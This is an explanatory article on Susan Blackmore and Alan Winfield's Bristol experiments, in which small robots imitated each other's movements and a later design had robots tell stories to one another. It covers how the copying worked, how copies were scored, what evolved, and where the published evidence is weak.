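# Susan Blackmore and Alan Winfield's artificial culture experiments with imitating robots

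## What were the imitating robots built to find out, and what was Blackmore's part?

In the artificial culture experiments, small wheeled robots watched one another move and imperfectly copied what they saw. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, ran the experiments with colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory from 2007. They carried out, with real robots, a thought experiment that the psychologist Susan Blackmore had published in 1999 about a group of machines whose only skill is imitation. Blackmore called the machines copybots, and the Bristol team kept the name. In *Experiments in artificial culture* (2021), Winfield and Blackmore reviewed more than ten years of the work and proposed a successor in which robots would tell each other stories.

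### Memes and the conditions for evolution

The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). His examples were tunes, catch-phrases, clothes fashions and ways of making pots, which pass from brain to brain by imitation in a broad sense. On this view, genes are only one kind of replicator, meaning information that is copied with variation and selection. Copies must inherit a resemblance to their originals and pass it on, but they must also differ somewhat, and some variants must be copied more than others. Blackmore (1999), in *Meme Machines and Consciousness*, holds that wherever these conditions are met, evolution must follow, without a designer.

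Blackmore defines a meme strictly, as whatever one individual copies from another by imitation. That excludes a good deal of learning and communication. A rat that learns to press a lever has learned alone. A honeybee's dance directs other bees to food, but they do not repeat the dance. In 2001 Blackmore also ruled out many animal traditions, such as oystercatchers' two local methods of opening mussels, because the methods do not compete within one population. She asked for experiments in which one animal watches another and then serves as the model for a third. These would show whether a skill survives several rounds of copying, and whether some variants are copied more successfully than others. A group of robots that copy each other is about the simplest way to set up such a chain.

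Memetics, the study of culture in these terms, has many critics. Blackmore (2018) lists their complaints in *Gene and Meme*, including that memes do not exist, that the analogy with genes is false and that nobody can specify the units. The last complaint applies less to the Bristol robots, because their memes are short sequences of turns and straight moves that an experimenter can read out of a robot's memory. This does not settle what the units of human culture are.

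### The copybots of 1999

Blackmore describes the copybots on pages 106 and 107 of her book *The Meme Machine* and develops the idea in an article from the same year. She observed that computers already copied files all the time, but without errors, so there was no variation and nothing could evolve. She therefore imagined robots that wander around a changing environment and imitate the sounds they hear, though not exactly. Each robot has simple senses, a device for making sounds, and a memory for the sounds it hears. The sounds it makes may depend on where it is or what it senses.

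Soon there are more sounds than any robot can copy, so some go unrepeated, and selection happens without anyone having programmed a preference. Blackmore guessed that sounds would spread if the robots could copy them accurately, remember them and tell them apart. She thought some would come to accompany particular events or positions, and that the result could be called a language. She labelled all this speculation. She also said the robots might instead copy gestures or whole-body movements and "evolve strange dances".

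Blackmore's main example was sound because she wanted to test her theory of language. *Consciousness in meme machines* (Blackmore, 2003) contrasts it with the theories of Merlin Donald and Terrence Deacon, in which a capacity for symbols or representation has to come first. Blackmore argues that imitation is the only threshold, and that a community of imitators will evolve language, with reference to things in the world emerging along the way. Copybots would test this because they would start with the ability to imitate but no language.

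By 2003 Blackmore believed that others had already done the test. The artificial intelligence researcher Luc Steels had built pairs of robots that played an imitation game. One robot made a sound, the other replied with a matching sound from its own repertoire, and the first tried to recognise the reply. Bart de Boer had shown that games like this lead to a shared system of vowels. Steels then worked with robots that looked at coloured shapes and came to agree on sounds for the shapes' features. Blackmore concluded that copybots existed and that "the prediction is confirmed". She admitted that she had wrongly supposed real copybots were a long way off, and that she had overlooked the need for shared gaze, since both parties must be looking at the same thing for a sound to acquire a shared meaning.

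The second admission weakens her prediction more than she acknowledged. Steels's robots had vision, lexicons and a way to categorize what they saw, and they followed the rules of a game. They show that robots can settle on a common vocabulary that nobody wrote for them, but not that imitation alone is enough, which was the distinctive part of her prediction. Steels described the aim of such research more broadly, as finding out how lexicons and grammars like those of natural language might arise and the mechanisms by which they keep evolving.

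### From no culture to a tradition

The Bristol robots copied movements. Early in the project, Winfield's *How and why do we have culture* (2008) mentioned adding "ears" to the robots so that they could chirp at each other. *First steps towards Artificial Culture in Robot Societies*, a 2011 poster on the project by Winfield, Erbas and colleagues, did include sound memes, but they came from a simulation of eight robots, while the real robots danced. The dances were made of turns and straight lines that referred to nothing, so these experiments could not test Blackmore's claim about language. They tested an earlier step in her argument, whether behaviour evolves once robots copy one another with errors.

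The team wanted to find out how a group of social animals passes from nothing recognisable as culture to what the Artificial Culture Project's *The Emergence of Artificial Culture in Robot Societies* calls "proto-culture". They originally planned to let a few tens of robots interact freely. Periods of copying would alternate with runs of a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by simulated breeding, so that successful memes became wired into the robots' controllers. Winfield told the press to expect primitive behaviours, perhaps even the beginnings of dance or language, according to Times Higher Education's *Will Big Brother be cultural watershed for robots?* The first published trials, described in Winfield and Erbas's *On Embodied Memetic Evolution and the Emergence of Behavioural Traditions in Robots*, were much smaller, with two or four robots and no genetic algorithm.

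In an interview with Nautilus, Winfield called the work "purely a science project" and the robot a microscope for studying questions about life, intelligence and culture. He has never presented giving robots a culture as an end in itself.

Recognising a robot culture would be a problem. Robin Durie, the philosopher on the team, asked at the outset how they could be sure they were not projecting human ideas of culture onto the machines. Winfield (2009), in *A working definition for artificial culture*, began from the folk definition of culture as "the way we do things around here", which applies as well to whales or robots as to people and implies that some other group does things differently. The full definition, on the Artificial Culture Project's blog (2009), requires sustained and measurable differences in behaviour between two or more groups of robots. The groups must have split off from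 a common ancestral group, and their behaviours must trace back to common roots in it. Two flocks of the same bird species with different songs are a rough natural parallel. Winfield and Erbas kept the core of this definition when they defined "artificial traditions" as lasting, measurable differences between the memes of robot groups, where those memes share ancestors.

The 2021 paper uses the cultural evolution researcher Alex Mesoudi's looser definition of culture as information that individuals acquire from others through imitation, teaching or language. A robot that learns a triangular dance from its neighbour has already acquired some culture under this definition. The 2009 definition requires groups to differ from each other, so a single group cannot have a culture, however much its dances change.

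The robots provided an unusually complete record of social change. The French sociologist Gabriel Tarde had wanted researchers to record, in as much detail as possible, the "succession of minute transformations" in their own town or village. Nobody seems to have done it. Winfield and Blackmore realised that a robot arena made it feasible, because a tracking system could log every movement while the robots reported their internal decisions over a wireless network. However, the researchers built this society themselves, so it differs greatly from the real communities Tarde wanted to document.

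### Why real robots

The team insisted on embodied imitation, in which a robot has only its own sensors to go on, although it would have been easy to let one robot send its movements to another as data. The Times Higher Education article describes an earlier experiment in which one robot developed a faulty wheel, other robots copied the wobble, and it spread through the group. The anecdote explains the appeal of embodied imitation, since a programmer writing a simulation would be unlikely to think of including such a wobble.

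Erbas, Bull and Winfield argue in *On the Evolution of Behaviours Through Embodied Imitation* (2015) that the programmer of a simulation decides how much error there is and of what kind, which may fix in advance what can emerge. Real cameras and motors make errors that nobody chose. People and monkeys would too, but an experimenter cannot inspect their internal calculations as one can a robot's. Building robots also forces researchers to specify exactly what their assumptions about imitation mean in practice. Winfield and Blackmore add that robots, like animals, have bodies that constrain what they can do, and see each other only from their own position.

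The argument from noise is good but not decisive. Real robots gave the team errors it had not designed, but a careful modeller could measure the errors of real cameras and motors, reproduce them in software and run the experiment thousands of times, which nobody can do with robots whose batteries last three hours at most. Physical noise is also hard to control and diagnose. When one robot copied a triangle badly and the next copy came out well, Winfield and Erbas could list possible causes, including changing light, but could not say which was responsible.

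### Who did what

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, paid for the project. *Lessons to be learned from society of robots* (2007), an announcement from the University of Exeter, lists six investigators at as many institutions, with Winfield as leader:

- Winfield, robotics, Bristol Robotics Laboratory
- John Crawford, theoretical biology, Abertay Dundee
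- Robin Durie, philosophy, Exeter
- Frances Griffiths, social science, Warwick
- Alistair Sutcliffe, computer science, Manchester
- Jenny Tennant Jackson, art history and cultural theory, Leeds Metropolitan

By 2011 the ecologist Jim Bown held the Abertay Dundee place. Mehmet Erbas, a doctoral student in Bristol, ran most of the experiments. Neither the 2007 list nor the 2011 list includes Blackmore.

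Blackmore's most visible contribution is her thought experiment, which the 2021 paper credits as the direct inspiration for the copybots. Ten years earlier, Winfield and Erbas had already cited the same pages of her book as the origin of the name, so the credit is more than a courtesy to a co-author. The funded project also grew out of an EPSRC workshop for academics from many disciplines, and Winfield was thinking about imitation in robot swarms by early 2006. It is unclear whether her book gave him that idea or suited one he already had.

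She also talked with Winfield for years at Memelab, an informal group that began meeting in her Bristol house and garden in 1998. The group resumed in 2006 after a break, and he joined that year. In *Memelab*, a diary of the meetings that she wrote up at least partly in 2021, Blackmore says the group ran few experiments of its own but contributed to many of its members' publications. One link between the group and the robot work is Larry Bull, a computer scientist and Memelab regular who co-wrote the 2015 paper.

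Blackmore's one documented contribution to the design of the trials is a selection rule, which determines which remembered movement a robot performs next. She suggested choosing at random, with equal odds for every movement in memory. Of the three rules that Winfield and Erbas tried, hers struck the best balance between too much variation and too little. Blackmore and Winfield both supplied ideas and material for the 2021 paper, and Winfield was lead author and did the final editing.

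The main dates run as follows:

- February 2006: Blackmore visits the robotics laboratory, and at Memelab that evening Winfield explains how imitation might emerge in robot swarms.
- April 2007: Exeter announces the project, with around 60 robots planned.
- August 2007: Memelab discusses Winfield's latest robots. The diary calls them "true teme machines", after the third replicator that Blackmore was proposing alongside genes and memes.
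- September 2007 to August 2011: the funded project runs, by the dates on the University of Exeter's *The Emergence of Artificial Culture in Robot Societies* page.
- August 2010: Winfield (2010) reports that all 50 of the laboratory's robots now carry an added computer board.
- 2011: Winfield and Erbas publish the first trials. In October Winfield shows Memelab a video of the robots and charts of how their dances descended from one another.
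- 2015: Erbas, Bull and Winfield publish experiments on the effect of memory size.
- August 2019: Memelab, with Dawkins and Mesoudi present, discusses artificial culture in robots.
- December 2021: Winfield and Blackmore publish their joint paper.

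## How did the robots copy one another, and what evolved?

The Bristol robots were e-pucks, two-wheeled machines 7 cm across, which moved around an arena 3 m square. Each had a single low-resolution camera. An e-puck's body is transparent, so the team fitted each one with a red skirt that the others could see.

### One round of copying

A robot is either a demonstrator or an observer, and it changes role after each turn. In the four-robot experiments of 2015 a round went like this:

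1. The demonstrator lights its LEDs for 35 seconds, long enough for an observer to scan the whole arena twice.
2. It turns the lights off, picks a movement from memory and performs it.
3. The observer follows the skirt with its camera, rotating on the spot if the skirt leaves its view.
4. The demonstrator blinks its lights for 1.6 seconds to mark the end, drives back to its starting place and becomes an observer.
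5. The observer works out what it saw, stores the result and becomes a demonstrator.

Haasdijk, Eiben and Winfield explain in *Individual, Social and Evolutionary Adaptation in Collective Systems* that there is no handshake between the robots. The demonstrator performs even if no robot has noticed its signal, and any robot that has noticed it may watch. In a group of four, a movement can therefore pass from one pair of robots to the other.

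The observer processes up to five camera frames a second. In each frame, the software locates the demonstrator's skirt and estimates the demonstrator's position, using the skirt's place in the image for direction and its apparent size for distance. The robots drive at 5.2 cm per second, so a demonstrator can travel at most 1.04 cm between frames, and the software discards any position that would require a larger move.

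The team made the path easier to recover by allowing only two kinds of motion, turns on the spot and straight runs at constant speed. A robot stays in place while turning, so two successive positions that coincide indicate a turn. Between turns the robot drives straight, so the software uses linear regression to fit a line through all the positions recorded there, then joins the lines into a path.

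Erbas and colleagues give (271 15) (21 15) (142 19) as a sample entry in a robot's memory. The first number in each pair is a heading in degrees, relative to the observer, and the second is a distance in centimetres. The observer recorded a robot that drove 15 cm, turned 110 degrees anticlockwise, drove 15 cm, turned another 121 degrees and drove 19 cm. The path is a lopsided triangle that ends about 2 cm from its starting point.

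The appendix to the 2021 paper uses a different notation, in which the first number is the size of the turn, and mistakenly describes the triangle as (60, 15) repeated three times. A robot that turns 60 degrees before each 15 cm run traces half a hexagon and finishes 30 cm from where it began. It has to turn 120 degrees each time to trace a triangle.

### Scoring a copy

The team measured each copy with a quality of imitation score, Qi, built from three parts:

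- Length: Ql = 1 − Σ|l(copy) − l(original)| ÷ Σ l(original)
- Angle: Qa = 1 − Σ|a(copy) − a(original)| ÷ Σ a(original)
- Segments: Qs = 1 − |N(copy) − N(original)| ÷ N(original)

Here l is the length of a straight move, a is the size of a turn and N is the number of straight moves. If the original and the copy have different numbers of moves, the sums for length and angle stop at the end of the shorter one. The formula allows unequal weights, but the team weighted the parts equally, so Qi = (Ql + Qa + Qs) ÷ 3.

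In an invented example, a robot performs a triangle with sides of 15, 15 and 15 cm and turns of 120, 120 and 120 degrees. The copy has sides of 15, 12 and 18 cm plus a stray 5 cm move, and its first three turns are 120, 100 and 130 degrees. The lengths differ by 6 cm out of 45, which gives a score of 0.87. The angles differ by 30 degrees out of 360, which gives 0.92. The copy has one more segment than the original three, which gives 0.67. The overall score, Qi, is 0.82.

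Erbas and colleagues count a copy as high quality if Qi is at least 0.85. None of the three parts can exceed 1, so a copy with any part at 0.5 or below averages at most 0.833, and they set the threshold slightly above that. The invented copy falls just short of the threshold, but would score 0.93 without the stray 5 cm.

Qi also compares moves strictly in order, so a spurious short move at the beginning misaligns every comparison after it. Winfield and Erbas ran into this problem in 2011, when a copy that looked good scored only 0.55. The copy was missing a short segment from the start of the original, and the score rose to 0.91 when they ignored that segment. Some low scores are therefore due more to how Qi lines up the moves than to bad copying.

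Before the 2015 runs, the team tested the procedure on a back-and-forth line, a triangle and a path with four turns, with five copies at each distance. Robots copied best from 1 m. At 0.5 m, the demonstrator kept leaving the observer's view, and the observer missed turns while rotating to catch up. From 1.5 m upwards, changes in the skirt's apparent size were harder to detect. Copies of the four-turn path usually came out simpler and copies of the line usually stayed simple, but a copied triangle could become simpler or more complicated. The team therefore started its robots with triangles and squares.

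### The figure of eight

The best-known result comes from a 2011 trial with two robots, each of which started with a triangle with 15 cm sides in memory. They stored everything they learned and chose what to perform by Blackmore's equal-odds rule. The first copy was poor, with a Qi of 0.47. It added two short segments, one at the start and one at the top corner, which turned the triangle into an angular figure of eight. The first robot then copied the figure of eight almost perfectly, with a Qi of 0.94.

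The miscopied form and its descendants made up 10 of the 13 performances in the trial. The robots performed the triangle twice more, but no robot went on to use a copy made from either performance.

Nothing in the program favoured the figure of eight. Each copy entered memory as a separate item, so a movement with several near-identical copies had several chances of being drawn, and every draw could add another copy. The team left out any measure of merit because it wanted to see whether the robots' bodies and sensors would shape the changes. Haasdijk and colleagues mention that the team could have favoured, for example, movements with a certain number of moves or with gentler turns.

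Repeat trials did not reproduce the figure of eight. Winfield and Erbas took this as typical of evolution, in which early accidents shape what follows. That is reasonable, but we cannot tell from a run of 13 performances whether a movement suits the robots or was lucky early on.

The same paper compares three selection rules, with one representative trial for each:

| Selection rule | Set-up | Outcome |
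|---|---|---|
| Always the latest movement learned | Two robots, a 25 cm square | Errors in angle and length built up fast, though the copies kept four segments |
| Random, weighted towards movements seen most often | Four robots in two pairs, a square and an L-shape, turns only in multiples of 90 degrees | Copies stayed close to the originals, and each pair occasionally performed the other's shape |
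| Random, equal odds | Two robots, a 15 cm triangle | The figure of eight appeared and spread |

Winfield and Erbas preferred Blackmore's rule because they judged that always performing the latest movement gives too much variation and the weighted rule too little. Their judgement of the weighted rule is doubtful, because the robots in that trial could only see and make right-angled turns, which removes most errors of angle before any selection rule applies. Winfield and Erbas attribute the good copies in that trial to this restriction, but in their conclusions they attribute the lack of variation to the rule. The number of robots and the starting shapes also differed between trials, whereas a fair comparison would have changed only the rule. Blackmore's rule may well still be the best of the three.

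### Did the movements become easier to copy?

The 2015 experiments kept Blackmore's rule and varied the robots' memory. Four robots stood 1 m apart, two with a triangle in memory and two with a square. Robots remembered only the latest movement they had learned in one condition, every movement in another, and the last five in the third, overwriting the oldest. The results cover ten runs with unlimited memory and ten with the five-movement limit.

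When robots remembered only the latest movement, one bad copy could erase what earlier copies had preserved. In the run that Erbas and colleagues describe, both observers happened to watch a square in the first round, so the triangle disappeared. The robots then missed turns as they copied the square, gradually simplifying it, and from the 23rd pattern onwards every movement was a single drive forward. Most runs in this condition ended with similarly simple movements.

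With more memory, a bad copy no longer replaced the good ones. In one run with unlimited memory, a triangle went through three accurate copies and then three poor ones. The resulting pattern was very easy to copy, and all its descendants scored above 0.94. In a run with memory limited to five movements, a V-shape appeared two copies after the triangle. By the end, 12 of the 20 patterns in the robots' combined memory descended from the V-shape.

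Erbas and colleagues argue that the movements had adapted to the robots. They explain that a small perceptual error can make a short move vanish, and that a robot detects a move directly towards or away from its camera only if the skirt changes size by enough pixels. Movements that avoid these difficulties survive copying better. The researchers compare the result with the linguist Simon Kirby's experiments, in which an artificial language became more structured and easier to learn as it passed through a group of people.

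The statistical evidence comes from clusters, which are groups of four or more movements linked by high-quality copies. Across the ten unlimited runs, copies made from members of clusters had an average Qi of 0.823, compared with 0.768 for all copies. With the five-movement limit, the averages were 0.829 and 0.757. Both differences were statistically significant, and the cluster average was higher in all twenty runs.

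However, part of the gap follows from how clusters are defined. Movements count as a cluster only if good copies link them, so selecting clusters also selects good copies. Erbas and colleagues reduced this bias by including bad copies made from cluster members, but the average for a cluster of seven still includes at least six copies scoring 0.85 or better. Even if copying quality were pure chance, some good copies would form clusters, and those clusters would average above the overall mean.

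A fairer baseline is easy to compute from the experimental logs. One would keep each run's family tree, shuffle the Qi scores at random among its links, find the clusters again and measure the gap, then repeat this thousands of times. If the real gap is clearly larger than the shuffled ones, some movements are easier to copy and pass that quality on to their copies. The long lines of near-perfect copies in the two runs above suggest that the real gap might be larger, but Erbas and colleagues do not report such a test.

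*The development of a robust symbolic communication system for robots* (2019) describes a later experiment with similar results, in which robots copied randomly generated symbols from one another. At first the symbols became harder to transmit, but after repeated rounds of imitation they took on particular structures and transmission improved.

Erbas and colleagues also claim to be the first to demonstrate the evolution of socially learned behaviour in groups of real robots. This holds only if "groups" means several physical robots. *Imitation in embodied agents results in self-organization of behavior* (Jansen, ten Thij and colleagues, 2004) had already described imitation games run on a real robot arm with a stereo camera. The agents began with no gestures and built up a shared repertoire. After each attempt, the initiator told the imitator whether the game had succeeded, which was help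 the Bristol robots lacked.

### Does forgetting help traditions?

Winfield and Blackmore describe the effect of memory size as perhaps the most unexpected finding of the series. The runs with the five-movement limit had fewer clusters, and those clusters were larger on average:

| | Unlimited memory | Last five movements |
|---|---|---|
| Mean number of clusters per run | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Mean cluster size | 6.88 | 8.33 |
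| Median of the runs' cluster sizes | 6.1 | 6.5 |

In *Evolving robot swarm behaviour suggests forgetting may be important to cultural evolution* (Robohub, 2015), Winfield treats each cluster as a tradition and argues that a healthy culture needs a smallish number of fairly persistent ones. He suggests that some forgetting, though not too much, may be necessary for culture to emerge. A plausible explanation is that a few easily copied movements can soon make up most of what a robot with a small memory has to choose from, while a robot with unlimited memory chooses from everything it has ever learned.

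The published numbers do not support Winfield's description of the difference as "clear and significant". Two of the ten limited-memory runs produced a single cluster each, of 20 and 14 movements, and these two account for the difference in mean size. Without the two largest values in each condition, the means are 5.9 for unlimited memory and 6.2 for limited. Erbas and colleagues report no statistical test comparing the conditions. Applying Welch's t-test, a standard comparison of two means, to their run-by-run figures gives a p-value of about 0.13 for the number of clusters and 0.40 for their size. Differences this large would not be unusual if memory size had no effect.

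The measure is also awkward because it covers the whole history of a run, while a tradition is presumably something the group still has. Four robots with five movements each can hold 20 movements in total, but one of the limited-memory runs had five clusters averaging 6.4 members, which makes 32. The counts must therefore include movements that the robots had already forgotten. The largest cluster's share of the final memory would be a better measure, but Erbas and colleagues give it only for their example run, where it was 60 per cent.

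Run length could also matter, since a longer run gives a cluster more time to grow. The family tree printed for unlimited memory contains 57 patterns, and the one for limited memory contains 74. The tables do not give the lengths of the other runs.

Winfield added that it would be unwise to draw big conclusions from such a limited study. The experiments do show that remembering only one movement is bad for traditions, because a single error can destroy them. Ten runs per condition are probably too few to tell whether remembering five movements is better than remembering all of them.

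### Copying with a goal

In all these trials, it made no difference to a robot which movement it performed. Erbas, Winfield and Bull's *Embodied Imitation-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2014) describes an experiment in which the movements did matter, because each robot had to find a short route from one corner of its compartment to the opposite one.

The robots learned by trial and error, with a standard method called Q-learning. A robot keeps a table with a value Q for every move in every place. After each move it updates the value:

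Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here, s is the place, a is the move, r is the reward and s′ is the new place. The learning rate α sets how far each experience shifts the value, and γ sets how much future rewards count. The robot usually makes the move with the highest value but occasionally makes a random one.

To this the researchers added fragments of movement that a robot had seen another robot make. A fragment carries no information about where the other robot was or whether the moves had helped it. The learner tries a fragment from time to time and abandons it as soon as its own table rates another move higher. It also keeps a score for each fragment:

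R = (times the average Q value rose after using it + 1) ÷ (times used + 1)

The learner uses fragments with a high R more often, which protects it from bad examples. In simulation, a useless path slowed learning when the learner tried it at a fixed rate, but caused no significant loss when R governed the rate and the initial chance of imitation was low.

The main simulations ran 100 times per condition on a grid of 100 by 100 cells with an obstacle in the middle. Agents that copied an expert kept a significant lead over solitary learners until about 15.5 million steps. Two beginners that copied each other were ahead only between about 4 and 9.5 million steps, and later fell slightly behind. Even beginners with full access to each other's tables did no better than solitary learners. A beginner's table is empty for places it has never visited, but an agent can try a copied sequence of moves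 anywhere.

With real robots, each compartment was 1.2 m square, and the software divided it into 10 by 10 cells. A run took 15,000 moves and about ten hours, so there were only four runs per condition. A learner watched for about 30 seconds and copied a fragment of five consecutive moves. It did this at the start and after every ten trips to the target, until it had ten fragments. In the original paper, Erbas and colleagues state that someone carried the learner across to watch. The 2021 paper and Robohub's *Noisy imitation speeds up group learning* (2013) describe robots that drove themselves over. The original paper is more detailed and is presumably right.

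According to Winfield's Robohub article, a robot took around 360 minutes to learn alone and around 60 when it could watch an expert. Two beginners gained less from each other, and only if one of them made a good start by luck that the other could learn from.

Copying errors were sometimes useful. In some runs, the fragments a robot used most were miscopies of what the other robot had done. Erbas and colleagues compare these errors to mutations, most of which do no good while a few help. Winfield and Blackmore write that errors sometimes led robots to learn even faster.

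Heavy use of a miscopied fragment means that it tended to raise the values in the robot's table, so the miscopy was helpful. This does not show that an accurate copy would have helped less. Testing that would require giving some robots error-free versions of the same fragments and comparing their learning times, which the experiment did not do. The simulated agents did copy perfectly, but they worked on a much larger grid, so their results cannot serve as the comparison.

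## What would storytelling robots add, and were they built?

A Copybot cannot predict what will happen when it performs a movement. The Storybots that Winfield and Blackmore proposed in 2021 would each carry a simulator to make such predictions, and would tell them to one another in spoken words. The simulator exists and has worked in several experiments with real robots. The storytelling appears to have produced no published results by December 2026.

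The idea of storytelling robots came from the psychologist Richard Gregory. In *When robots start telling each other stories…* (Robohub, 2013), Winfield recalls Gregory saying, in about 2006, that Winfield would "really be onto something" once the robots told each other stories. Winfield first thought of using e-pucks that remembered everything that had happened to them. They would exchange fragments of these life stories by imitation, much as the Copybots exchanged dances. *When robots tell each other stories* (Winfield, 2017) describes the later design, which uses speech instead and relies on a simulator from work on robot safety.

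### A simulator inside the robot

Winfield calls the simulator a consequence engine. It contains a model of the robot's surroundings, a model of the robot itself and an exact copy of the program that controls the robot. It runs alongside the real controller, which can drive the robot perfectly well without it. Winfield and Blackmore describe a cycle that goes roughly like this:

1. Tracking software locates nearby objects and robots and sets up the model of the surroundings to match.
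2. The engine takes one action that the robot could perform next and simulates the following 10 seconds.
3. An evaluator rates the outcome, for example by whether the robot hits anything.
4. The engine does the same for each of the other possible actions, typically about 30 in all.
5. The evaluator passes its ratings to the real controller, which chooses an action with their help.

The cycle repeats every half second. Each cycle runs thirty 10-second simulations, or 300 seconds of simulated time, so the simulator has to run at least 600 times faster than real time.

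The engine also has to predict what other robots will do. In *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, Winfield (2018) describes a test in which one robot with an engine drove down a corridor past five robots without one. The engine modelled each of the others as keeping its speed and direction unless it met an obstacle. This simple model was enough to keep them all outside the robot's safety radius. Winfield describes the extra distance travelled as fairly small, but Scientific American reports that the robot took 50 per cent longer than when it drove straight through.

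In the pedestrian experiment, which Mathias Schmerling and Chen Yang programmed and ran, two robots with engines approached each other head-on. Usually one of them predicted a collision and turned first, and they passed smoothly. Sometimes each wrongly predicted that the other would go straight on, so both turned at the same moment towards the same side and blocked each other again. They then shuffled about like two people on a pavement before getting past, which nobody had programmed them to do.

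Winfield and Blackmore write that the robots passed smoothly four times out of five. There were only five runs in the 2018 paper, so the dance happened once. The 95 per cent confidence interval for how often it would happen is about 0.5 to 72 per cent. The experiment shows that the dance can occur and why, but gives almost no idea of how common it is.

In another experiment, a robot with an engine could save only one of two others that were heading for danger. In three of five trials, it set off towards one and then switched to the other. Winfield attributes this partly to the engine's continual re-evaluation, which makes the robot "pathologically indecisive". The basic engine clears its results at the end of every cycle, so a robot that collects stories needs a separate, longer-lasting memory.

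### How a story would travel

Winfield and Blackmore chose the NAO, a small humanoid robot, for the Storybots because it has microphones, loudspeakers and ready-made speech software. Suppose robot A's engine simulates a left turn and predicts a crash. Instead of turning, A says, "If I turned left, I would collide with the wall." Robot B's software recognizes the words and converts them into an action. B's engine then simulates this action, rather than one it generated itself, and evaluates the result.

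Winfield and Blackmore admit that "narrated cognition" would be a more accurate name for this than "story". In 2018 Winfield distinguished fictions, which describe actions the robot only simulated, from histories, which describe actions it carried out. He also suggested that a care robot could explain its behaviour to an elderly person, for instance by saying that it turned left to avoid bumping into them.

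The programmer decides in advance what each word means to both robots, so storybots would start with a shared language. Blackmore expected her original copybots to evolve one, but Winfield and Blackmore say they are not trying to do this with the storybots. Using words would also change the kind of errors the robots make. A Copybot can misjudge an angle by any amount, whereas a robot with a small vocabulary would hear most slightly distorted words correctly but occasionally mistake one word for another, which could reverse the meaning of a story.

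Stories could change through re-imagining as well as mishearing. In Nautilus' *Robots Show Us Who We Are* (2022), Winfield explains that the listener would re-imagine the story as its own before retelling it. If B's simulator predicts something different from what A said, B could pass on its own version. The experimenters could replay the simulation inside each robot to see where a story changed.

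However, the design has a gap, because each robot's engine sets up its model to match that robot's own surroundings. If B stands where A stood, B's engine will already have tested a left turn and found the wall. If B is somewhere else, a left turn may lead to open floor, and B's simulation will contradict the story. A useful warning would have to include where A was, and B would have to rebuild that scene in its simulator. Winfield described this step in 2018 for a care robot that answers "what would you do if I fell down?", but the 2021 account of robots listening to each other does not include it.

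Winfield and Blackmore consider whether the story would mean anything to B and answer that "arguably it does", because B can simulate the story and so "experience" its sensory inputs and consequences. They have a point. A tape recorder could repeat A's sentence, but B would connect the words with an action it can perform and the result of that action. If B then avoided a wall it had only heard about, it would be reasonable to say the story had meant something to it, at least in a practical sense.

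Because of the gap in the design, B might attach the right action to the wrong place, so even that kind of meaning is uncertain. The word "experience" also goes beyond what the design supports. B would calculate what its sensors would register, but nothing suggests that it would feel anything. Winfield wrote in 2018 that his robots arguably do not know about anything.

In the experiment that came closest to testing the listener's side, one robot worked out another's goals. When the demonstrator took a detour, the observer used its own simulator to work out whether the detour was necessary, and copied it only if the demonstrator could have gone straight. Robots can therefore use their simulators to interpret another robot's actions, but no one has yet tested whether they could interpret speech the same way.

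### Dennett's tower

Winfield and Blackmore place all their robots in a scheme by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the Tower of Generate-and-Test, from *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). On every floor, creatures produce variations and test them, but they do it in different ways:

- Darwinian creatures vary in their genes, and death removes the bad designs. All living things belong here.
- Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try out actions and repeat the ones that bring rewards.
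- Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, test actions in an internal model first and discard the bad ones without trying them.
- Gregorian creatures, named after the same Richard Gregory, use "mind-tools" such as words, numbers and scissors, which they inherit from others and improve. Humans are the only known example.

Each floor holds only some of the creatures from the floor below, as Winfield explains in Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures*. All Skinnerian creatures are Darwinian, for example, but many Darwinian creatures are not Skinnerian. The 2021 paper classifies the robots as follows:

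| Robot | Darwinian | Skinnerian | Popperian | Gregorian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Copybots | Yes | No | No | No |
| Copybots that also learn by trial and error | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Robots with a consequence engine | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Storybots | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Winfield and Blackmore place the Copybots on the ground floor because the robots have no internal model. They cannot predict the consequences of a dance before performing it, so they are not Popperian, and a creature must be Popperian to be Gregorian. The Copybots therefore don't count as Gregorian, even though Gregorian creatures depend on learning from others and the Copybots do little else.

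By the same reasoning, Storybots should not be Gregorian either. They do not learn from rewards, so they are not Skinnerian, and in Dennett's tower a creature has to be Skinnerian before it can be Popperian. Winfield and Blackmore concede that skipping a floor is "a serious break" with the tower's evolutionary origins and cumulative nature. This concession is not in their June 2021 preprint, so they must have added it while revising. They justify the break by saying that nobody can yet evolve each ability in turn in robots, and that they have already built Skinnerian learning into other robots.

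That is a fair excuse for an engineer, who can install abilities in any order. But it means the table lists what programmers have put into each robot, and provides no evidence about how one kind of mind leads to the next. The Darwinian column is weaker still, because the robots qualify on the grounds that their makers chose their designs from many possible ones, which is equally true of ordinary household appliances.

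The tower was one of the inspirations for the consequence engine. Winfield and Blackmore note that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith found that the tower left out a way of judging the outcomes an internal model predicts, without which the model is useless. The Bristol team had run into the same problem and built the evaluator to solve it.

### The proposed experiments

In the simplest experiment, several robots would pass a story along and the researchers would record how it changed. They would first have to adjust how loudly the robots speak, how sensitive their microphones are and which way they face, so that the robots misheard some of the story but not all of it. Unlike with the Copybots, the researchers would choose the amount of noise, though not which words it affects.

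For longer experiments, each robot would have a memory of events, of its own actions, of the predictions that led to those actions, and of stories with the name of the robot that told them. When two robots met, each would wait for a random number of seconds. The one whose timer ran out first would speak, and the other would listen. Winfield and Blackmore suggest several ways to choose a story:

- At random, with equal odds. Combined with a limited memory, which they thought had helped the Copybots' traditions, this might let a few stories take over by luck.
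- By danger. The robot would run every story it remembers through its engine and tell the one with the worst outcome.
- By teller. The robot would prefer stories from the robot whose stories the group had retold most often, or whose stories it rated as most dangerous. It might also wait a few extra seconds before speaking to a prestigious robot.

Choosing stories by danger is the most promising option, because a story's content would affect whether it spreads. It would probably favour alarming stories over accurate ones. If a robot misheard a story and the new version led to a worse crash in the simulator, the robots would choose that version over the original. An experimenter could count how many of the surviving warnings were true and compare that with the number under random retelling.

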